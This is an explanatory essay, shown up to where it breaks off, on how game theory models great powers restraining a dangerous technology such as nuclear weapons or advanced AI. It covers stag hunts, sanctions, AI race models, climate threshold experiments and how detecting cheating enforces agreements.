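# How great powers can jointly restrain a dangerous technology, and how sanctions and threats work on states that refuse

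## What game do states play when one technology endangers them all?

Mutual restraint among great powers means that rival states each hold back from developing or spreading a technology they all consider dangerous. This is hard to achieve because no authority above states can make them keep their promises. A state that holds back may fall behind one that does not, and a single state that goes ahead may endanger everyone. Most of the historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons, and researchers now apply the same reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their main tool is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

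The players in this game are states, and each has a set of possible choices. Every combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player overall. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A combination is an equilibrium when every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. John Nash defined the idea in 1950. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for it by asking whether anyone would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at once. Players can settle into an equilibrium that all of them dislike, because none of them gains by changing its own choice alone.

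Unlike firms, states mostly cannot go to court when another party breaks an agreement. Jervis (1978) concluded in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a policy that would benefit everyone if all followed it may therefore be disastrous for a state that follows it alone. An agreement between states thus has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach. It can include inspections and penalties, provided the other parties would have reason to carry out the penalties.

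### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

Suppose two states can each pause work on a technology or advance it. In this invented example, a state scores 3 if it advances alone, 2 if both pause, 1 if both advance and 0 if it pauses alone. Each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, because it scores 3 instead of 2 if the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the other advances. So both advance and score 1, although both would have scored 2 if they had paused.

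This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with a game of this form in January 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners tempted by a prosecutor to confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and they did not always defect. Nash commented that repetition matters. If play has no fixed end, it is an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Rivals can escape the dilemma this way as long as they can punish a defection in a later round, but a technology that gave its first owner a lasting advantage might remove that chance.

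Suppose the game also includes a shared danger, meaning a loss that falls on every state whichever of them causes it. If one or both states advance, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10. That reduces each state's payoff by 2 on average unless both pause.

| What happens | No shared danger | Danger if either advances | Danger only if both advance |
|---|---|---|---|
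| This state advances alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both advance | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| This state pauses alone | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Name of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

With the danger included, a state whose rival pauses earns 1 by advancing and 2 by pausing, so it does better to pause. If the rival advances, the state earns −1 by advancing and −2 by pausing, so it still does better to advance. The disaster may happen whether or not the state pauses, and pausing would only make it fall behind. The game now has two equilibria, both pausing and both advancing, and each state prefers the mutual pause. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which hunters will eat venison if they all keep their posts, but one who runs off after a hare leaves the others with nothing.

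The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected loss from disaster exceeds the 1 point a state gains by advancing against a paused rival. If a disaster would take 10 points from a state, its probability must be above 10%. Formal models of AI races study the same threshold under less crude assumptions.

Even above the threshold, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and advancing earns p − (1 − p), so pausing is better only when p is more than one half. A state needs more confidence in its rival when pausing alone is worse. If pausing alone were worth −4 instead of −2, the state would need to be more than 75% sure that its rival would pause, even though the value of a mutual pause would be unchanged.

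Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force driving states apart. He gave the example of the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. They disagreed about the bottom row of the table. Jervis concluded that cooperation is more likely when a state can withstand being cheated, because it can then wait and see what the other does. Cooperation also becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings greater benefits, when cheating brings smaller ones, when an all-out race would do more harm, or when each side expects the other to cooperate.

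Talk alone may not create that expectation. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* sets out an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that applies to the stag hunt in the table. Whatever a state plans to do, it does better if its rival pauses. A state that pauses gets 2 instead of −2, and a state that advances gets 1 instead of −1. Even a state that secretly intends to advance would therefore promise to pause, hoping to persuade its rival to pause, so the promise doesn't reveal what the state plans to do. The mutual pause is still an equilibrium, and two states that trusted each other would keep to it, but they need a reason other than promises to trust each other.

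Governments have reasoned about rivals in much this way without any game theory. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would waste a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would.

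Both games leave a lot out. They assume two players who move once, at the same time, and who remain the same people with the same aims. Jervis pointed out that real leaders cannot bind their successors. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that scholars need better models of how states enforce agreements. The tables are most useful for showing which facts would have to change for restraint to hold.

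### Chicken and the weakest link

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each would most like the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. The states in the last column of the table are playing chicken, since the danger there arises only if both advance, perhaps because racing makes them careless. A state's best reply to a rival that advances is to pause (a payoff of 0 rather than −1), and its best reply to a rival that pauses is to advance (3 rather than 2). In each equilibrium one state advances and the other gives way, so both have a motive to look committed early.

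Many Cold War strategists treated nuclear rivalry as a game of chicken. Zagare objects in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that neither side attacking is not an equilibrium of that game, so chicken is an odd explanation for decades without a superpower war. If two states developing a dangerous technology are playing chicken, a mutual pause is also unstable, even though both dread the race.

When any one state can trigger the disaster, restraint is what economists call a weakest-link public good. A public good is one that everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air, and normally the contributions add up. With a weakest-link good the smallest contribution sets the level for all. If each family on a low island keeps up its own stretch of sea wall, the worst stretch decides whether the island floods. (The opposite case is a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution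 counts, as when one laboratory finds a cure.)

Weakest-link goods should suffer less from free riding, since no one else's extra effort can make up for a player's own shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in turn. Their results strongly supported the theory that free riding is least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot ones. This is mildly encouraging for restraint, but states often cannot see what a rival's laboratories are doing before they make their own choice. One holdout, meaning a state that stays outside an agreement for whatever reason, can also be enough to undo the restraint of the rest, and a holdout becomes more likely as more states are able to build the technology. If ten states could each build it, and each were independently 95% certain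 to hold back, the chance that all ten did so would be only about 60%.

### Threats and sanctions

A state that dislikes another state's best reply can try to change the payoffs that make it best. It usually does so with a threat, a declared intention to impose a cost if the target does, or fails to do, a particular thing. Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act that has not begun. In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for a threat meant to stop or reverse an act under way, because he found no English equivalent of "deterrence" for that case.

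To deter an adversary, a state can lay a minefield and wait, leaving the adversary to decide whether anything happens. Compelling an adversary usually requires the state to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives in, so it must choose pressure that it can bear for that long. Compellence also needs a deadline, and its demands are vaguer. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

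Schelling insisted that every coercive threat also contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes he won't be shot if he stops. This coercive assurance is very easy to give in deterrence, because every day without punishment confirms it. It is harder to give in compellence, because a government told to retreat a mile has to believe that no demand for a second mile will follow.

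Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that states impose on another state because of its conduct. A government can threaten them in advance as deterrence, or impose them and offer to lift them in return for compliance, which is called compellence. Sanctions can also serve containment, which limits what a holdout can obtain, build or spread, whether or not it changes its mind. For example, keeping a rival from buying reactor parts is useful even if the rival still wants a nuclear bomb.

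Schelling saw cutting off supplies as attractive because the pressure builds slowly, the target has to decide when to end it, and no single moment provokes a fight. In June 1945, when French troops were occupying a part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew, and they did. But the French army depended entirely on those supplies and the two countries were allies, so this was about as easy a case for sanctions as a government could hope for.

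Zagare calls a threat credible if carrying it out would be rational for the state that makes it, and capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if it had left things alone. In Zagare's models, a capable threat does not guarantee deterrence, but deterrence always fails without one. A target that would rather act and be punished than stay in its current situation will act even if it firmly believes the threat. A state with little to lose may be in that position.

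### The label "rogue state"

American officials have often had a special name for states they thought hard to deter. Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985. In 1990, according to MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998), Pentagon leaders facing the end of the Cold War began to warn of well-armed Third World powers. "Rogue state" became the standard term under President Clinton, and a Hoover Institution essay traces its first official use to a speech he gave in Brussels about missiles from countries such as Iran and Libya. In *Confronting Backlash States* (1994), Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, called for a strategy to contain and eventually transform such regimes, usually listed as Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

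Until the 1970s, "rogue" described governments that treated their own people abhorrently, according to Litwak (2000), who had served on Clinton's National Security Council staff. After 1979, when the State Department began reporting annually on state-sponsored terrorism, the test became how a state behaved abroad. In June 2000 the department replaced the term with "states of concern", a change that Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, called welcome and overdue. But by May 2001 Litwak (2001), in *'Rogue' Labels Put U.S. in Straightjacket*, was complaining that the Bush administration had revived the old label.

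Litwak objects that the "rogue" label has no standing in international law and that Washington applied it selectively, though he does not dispute that these governments were threatening. Cuba was sometimes on the list, largely because of voters in south Florida, although it had no programme for weapons of mass destruction. Syria used terrorism as an instrument of policy but stayed off the list because the United States needed it for the Middle East peace process. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, likewise found that no objective criteria had ever defined the term.

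The "rogue" label also limited what American governments could do. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed that the North would freeze its nuclear weapons activity in exchange for two reactors less suited to making bombs. Critics in Congress called the deal a giveaway, and Litwak argues that any bargain with a "rogue", even one with concessions on both sides, is open to the charge of appeasement. That weakens coercion too, because a government that would be attacked at home for rewarding compliance will struggle to convince the other state that it will deliver the reward.

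In game theory, as *Deterrence theory (2010)* explains, an actor is rational if it chooses the outcome it prefers, whatever its preferences are and however it came by them. The leaders of states called "rogue" in the 1990s could meet this definition, even though the label also suggested that they were irrational and acted on nihilistic impulse. A ruler who values a weapon above his country's trade is rational in this sense, and a threat to that trade may fail because he has already decided that the weapon is worth more.

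## How dangerous must the technology be, and how well understood, before rivals prefer restraint?

Once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds what a state gains by advancing alone, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Several researchers have tried to work out how large that loss must be in a race to build advanced AI. Some write about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, and others about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. Their answers differ, mainly because they assume different things about what a state achieves by holding back. Climate economists have similarly asked whether countries can cooperate when they know that a catastrophe is possible but not what would set it off.

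### More rivals and more information

Most later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's safe success falls from 1 if it feels no enmity towards the rival to 0, the same as a disaster, if it feels full enmity.

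In equilibrium, each team cuts its care until a further cut would cost as much in added risk as it would gain in added chances of winning. The added risk matters to a team only in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams that is half of all cases and with five it is a fifth, so five teams take less care than two. For teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

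| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a leader can learn that a rival is close. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but one with a rival just behind must give up almost all caution to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing prepare for an average rival. Lower enmity makes everyone safer. If two fully informed teams minded losing only half as much, the chance of disaster would fall from 42% to 23%.

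Extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, only weak teams take risks. A weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

The harmful information in this model is about how close the race is. Rivals still need a way to find out whether the others are keeping their promises, because an agreement could hardly survive without one.

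The model also cannot show when rivals would rather stop, because every team in it has to race. It assumes that a team never loses more from a disaster than it would gain by winning, which is strange for a technology that might kill everyone.

### When pausing becomes the best reply

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed both of those assumptions. In their model two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and a safe win is worth 1. Four quantities decide what each state should do:

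- The capability gap is the leading state's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, sets what the loser gets. A state that loses the race safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control of the AI, C, falls on both states. At C = 2 it is twice as large as the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how loosely capability decides the winner. When it is small, a slight edge almost settles the race.

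A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, compared with no chance for a state that pauses and wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. An older survey gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, W is 1 and uncertainty is 0.2. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 67.9%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Its expected payoff is 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 0.76, so above that point a state should pause if its rival does.

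If the rival races, a state that races too expects 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, since whoever wins will have taken the risk. A state that pauses wins only 32.1% of the time, but its wins are safe, so it expects 0.321 − 0.679 × 0.15C. Pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.16.

This gives three outcomes for equal rivals. When C is below 0.76 both race, which Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16 the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust. Above 2.16 each state should pause whatever the other does, which they call safe harmony. Their formulas give quite different thresholds in other conditions:

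| Conditions for equal rivals | Both race | Trust decides | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, uncertainty 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

Halving the uncertainty makes racing more tempting because it raises a racing state's chance of beating a pausing rival from 68% to 82%. Racing is less tempting when the winner's advantage is smaller, because the loser keeps more.

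The fourth outcome, subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the leader has a head start of 0.3, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.2. The leader wins 82% of the time if both states make the same choice, and 68% of the time if it pauses while the other races. It should therefore pause, whatever its rival does, once C exceeds about 0.15. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 18% to 32% by racing, and should do so unless C exceeds about 1.88. When C lies between those values, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, and about a 5% chance of catastrophe remains.

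C compares the catastrophe with the stakes of the race, so much of the disagreement about racing is about how bad it would be to lose. These thresholds look low to anyone who puts C far above 9, as someone might who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction. But a government may dread defeat almost as much as extinction, which makes C small. Suppose it values victory at 1, defeat at −9 and extinction at −10. Converted to the model's scale, where victory is 1 and defeat is 0, extinction is −0.1. C is therefore 0.1, and this government should race under every set of conditions in the table.

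Fear of defeat matters this much partly because one state still wins in the end, safely, even when both pause. "Pause" in this model means slower, more careful development, not a ban under which nobody builds the technology. The model also assumes that enough care reduces the risk to zero.

In the equations, the 15% sets both the risk that a racing state takes and the speed that it gains. With equal rivals, W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.2, raising the figure to 30% lowers the first threshold from 0.76 to about 0.29 but raises the second from 2.16 to about 3.06. A more dangerous race would make a mutual pause easier to keep, but a state would need to fear catastrophe more before it paused alone.

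Roussel and colleagues list several things that a model of a single choice by two players leaves out. Real states can revise their decisions. A state might pause until further safety work brought little benefit and then sprint, or it might keep developing the technology but with more care. More states would probably shrink the range in which a pause is rational, as the earlier race model suggests. Governments may disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, or misjudge who is ahead. A state that loses the race may later build its own superintelligence, which could also cause a disaster. And a governing party facing an election may not choose what is best for the country in the long run.

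Roussel and colleagues think mutual restraint is getting more likely because people's estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and a 2023 declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but the thresholds depend on how governments would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, which it doesn't show.

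### Does racing pay whatever the rival does?

Advocates of racing have gained influence too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. It attributes the case for racing to the beliefs that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that rivals are racing or soon will. On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

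Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. Breakout is a rapid or secret advance by one party, meant to succeed before the others can respond. Hunter Ash wrote that fear of catastrophe would restrain a state only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

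In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, only if the expected gain from pulling ahead outweighs the added danger. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first, but a country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with a probability x of less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) before c is subtracted, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that gain is more than c.

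Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country still has a 25% chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. A 15% chance of catastrophe would outweigh that gain, and make the game a stag hunt, if each country lost more than about 13 points in the catastrophe.

In this model, a country would not hold back alone, however large c is. Once its rival accelerates, both suffer c anyway, and the country's own choice affects only who comes first. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because a cautious state in their model sometimes wins, and then there is no catastrophe. Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. If only the first superintelligence can cause a disaster, one careful state reduces the risk, but if the race itself causes the disaster, for instance by provoking a war, a lone pause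 may do little good.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. Each round may bring AGI, which ends the game, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint can survive even when racing would bring a larger return once AGI arrives, provided that normal development earns more in the meantime and AGI does not seem imminent. Suppose accelerating alone would be worth 1 point more than restraint when AGI arrives. To keep a country from defecting, normal development must earn about 0.11 points more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a full point more if the chance is 50%. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder, even if nothing else has changed.

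A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, answers Ash with a simpler model in which nobody gains or loses if neither side builds. A state that builds alone gains V, the value of victory, if it keeps control and loses D, the harm of doom, if it does not. It should prefer a joint pause once the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance is enough. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if doom were just as bad as victory is good.

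That formula leaves out how bad defeat is, because nobody is defeated if nobody builds. A government that dreads losing should therefore prefer a ban it trusts to a slowdown that still produces a winner. But the more it fears defeat, the surer it must be that its rival will pause too. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and defeat is as bad as victory is good. If the chance of doom is 12%, a state should pause only if it is at least about 81% sure that its rival will. If the chance is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure.

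Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if control failed. Even under control, it would give a few people the power to overrule their own country's institutions. They conclude that two well-informed states would both prefer not to build it, which makes the game a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt.

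In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could survive imperfect checks on compliance. But they chose the scores to illustrate a stag hunt, and with other scores a state might need to be much more confident in its rival. And a ruler who wanted more power at home might welcome the third danger.

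Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which restraint fails. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival will then build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but reply that a country can influence what its opponent does. In this example, an agreement that lowered the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

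Abraham and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman more than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups find that a severe enough shared danger produces a stag hunt, and that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even then. They disagree about whether the danger is that severe, and none of their numbers come from measurements of it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, likewise found that conditions for cooperation could appear once its model of the race included existential risks that build up over time.

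### Knowing where the danger begins

All of these models give every player the same estimate of the danger. In climate negotiations, countries agreed that warming could pass a dangerous point, even though no one could yet say where that point was. The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of how this uncertainty affects cooperation.

Normally each country bears the full cost of cutting its emissions and gets only a small share of the benefit, so it does too little. A catastrophic threshold changes that if everyone knows where it is. If the others have done their part, one country's shortfall will cause the catastrophe, so it is in that country's interest to do its part too. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but so is doing nothing, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. If nobody knows where the threshold is, one country's cuts only slightly reduce the odds of catastrophe.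 When the uncertainty is wide enough, that small reduction is worth less to the country than the cuts cost, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early laboratory test of cooperation against a shared catastrophe in 2008. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If they fell short, everyone lost it with a probability the students knew in advance. When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% only one of ten did, and at 10% none did.

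The failures at 10% were sensible, since nobody should pay €20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing €40. At 90% the danger was severe and known, yet only half the groups succeeded. The other half would have done better to cooperate, because a student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, while one who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of uncertainty on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten, without mentioning the climate to them. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought by anyone in the group paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for their group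 and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad a catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure what would trigger it. When the threshold for avoiding catastrophe was 150 chips and the loss was €15, eight of ten groups reached the threshold. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with a spinning wheel to pick the number afterwards, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. In 16 of them the total was so low that the catastrophe was certain before the wheel turned, and in the other four its probability was at least 80%.

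It also affected whether the students kept their pledges. With a known threshold, 98% of them contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and a typical group pledged about 158 chips but contributed 77. Two groups with a known threshold still failed to reach it, and in each, a single student had contributed far less than promised.

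The rules of the game explain most of this. Suppose a group of ten has already bought 100 chips and the threshold lies between 100 and 200. Another expensive chip costs its buyer €1. It cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member, and pays each member another 5 cents. The buyer gets back 20 cents, although the group as a whole gets €2. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each expensive chip bought within that range cuts the chance by ten points and returns €1.55 to its buyer. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the return is 80 cents. The buyer therefore gains only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

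In a second experiment, published in 2014 as *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range to see whether cooperation would collapse near that line. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 80% of groups avoided the catastrophe when the threshold was exactly 150, 40% did when the range was 145 to 155, and none did when it was 140 to 160 or wider.

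In both experiments the students bought their chips only once, so nobody could react to what the others did. Hurlstone and colleagues used ten rounds, with 240 people in groups of six. Nine of ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was $120. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, the average group had a 42% chance of success, much better than in the one-shot games. Its members paid in a total of $101, compared with the equilibrium of about $11 that the researchers calculated. People cooperate more than this theory predicts when they can see what the others do.

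Some groups got a warning halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their average chance of success was 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been luck. Only two of the ten warned groups paid in the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each member only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

All these players at least knew the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Governments deciding about AI are closer to that position. Katzke and Futerman describe researchers as divided even on how likely a loss of control is. An agreement would have to set a limit, perhaps on an AI system's abilities or on the computing power used to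 train it, and each state could argue that the danger began slightly above that limit.

So ignorance can make rivals safer or less safe, depending on what they don't know. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more care when they don't know how close their rivals are. In the threshold experiments, groups cooperated less when they didn't know where the danger began. Research that showed more precisely where the danger begins could therefore make restraint easier, while better intelligence about a rival's progress could speed up the race.

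The groups of students in the 2012 study differed only in what they knew about the threshold and the loss, so the experiment could isolate the effect of that knowledge. The gap between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 is too large to attribute to chance. The study is good evidence that fear of a shared catastrophe does not guarantee cooperation, even among people who can talk and who all want to avoid it. It cannot show how much uncertainty two governments could tolerate. Governments have years to negotiate and can punish each other outside the game, for example through trade, and both should make restraint easier. They also answer to voters, generals and companies with aims of their own.

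The biggest difference is rivalry. A student who held back chips saved a few euros and gained no power over anyone else, whereas a state that broke an agreement on a dangerous technology might expect to dominate the states that kept it. One student could also make up for another's shortfall by contributing extra chips, but restraint in a race to build superintelligence may be a weakest-link good, meaning that the least restrained state determines the outcome for everyone.

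## What stops a rival from cheating in secret?

The prospect of later punishment can deter rivals from cheating, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if they care enough about the future. But states can respond only to cheating they detect, and they must detect it early enough for a response to help.

### How a long future enforces a promise

Suppose two states choose in every period whether to hold back or break out. Each holds back until the other breaks out, and after that both race forever. Let C be a state's payoff from a period of mutual restraint, T its payoff in the period when it breaks out, and R its payoff from a period of racing. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The weight is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next period.

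Permanent restraint is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Breaking out is worth T now and R in every later period, or T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that restraint is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

The fraction divides the immediate gain from breaking out by the drop from the breakout payoff to the race payoff. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, C = 2 and R = 1), δ has to be at least 0.5. If breaking out were worth 11 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

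Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a version of this condition in which cheating takes time to discover. The cheat gets the breakout payoff until the other side notices, so slow detection, like impatience, makes cheating more attractive. Suppose a government discounts the future at 10% a year, and the payoffs are 3 for cheating undetected, 2 while both sides comply and 1 after the agreement collapses. The agreement then holds as long as the other side notices cheating within about seven years. That might be fast enough for a tariff dispute, where the injured state can retaliate whenever it finds out, but it is far too slow for a technology that could give the cheat a decisive lead in one year.

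Fearon's main point is that a long future can also delay agreement. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about the terms. In his model, two states would each accept either of two deals but prefer different ones, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. The more a state cares about the future, the more its preferred deal is worth to it and the less it loses by waiting. In one of his examples, states that discount the future at 10% a year take a year on average to agree. At 5%, his formula gives two years.

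Those figures come from the slowest of the model's equilibria. States can also usually compromise on intermediate terms, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory does not yield a clear prediction about delay when they can. Under a lopsided deal, the disadvantaged state has more reason to cheat.

Governments rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they think they could not enforce, so the negotiations scholars can study are mostly ones in which cheating seemed manageable. This selection effect makes quarrels over terms look like the main obstacle to agreement.

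### When a breakout could be final

The repeated game assumes that an injured state can always punish the cheat later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption for a joint pause in AI development. A leading country and a follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. If one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and restart its own programme within the response window, the time in which a response is still useful.

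Gan values a country's survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value, and its probability depends on how many countries advance:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
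| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma despite the shared danger, so the pause needs monitoring to survive. If the rival detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average and stops being worthwhile once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This threshold is the same fraction as in the repeated game, but here it applies to the chance of timely detection instead of the weight on the future.

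The threat to restart is credible because the injured country gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and only 0.6 from waiting. Detection doesn't have to be quick. The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, and a monitoring system that takes 31 months on average to discover a secret programme has a 32% chance of discovering it within those 12 months.

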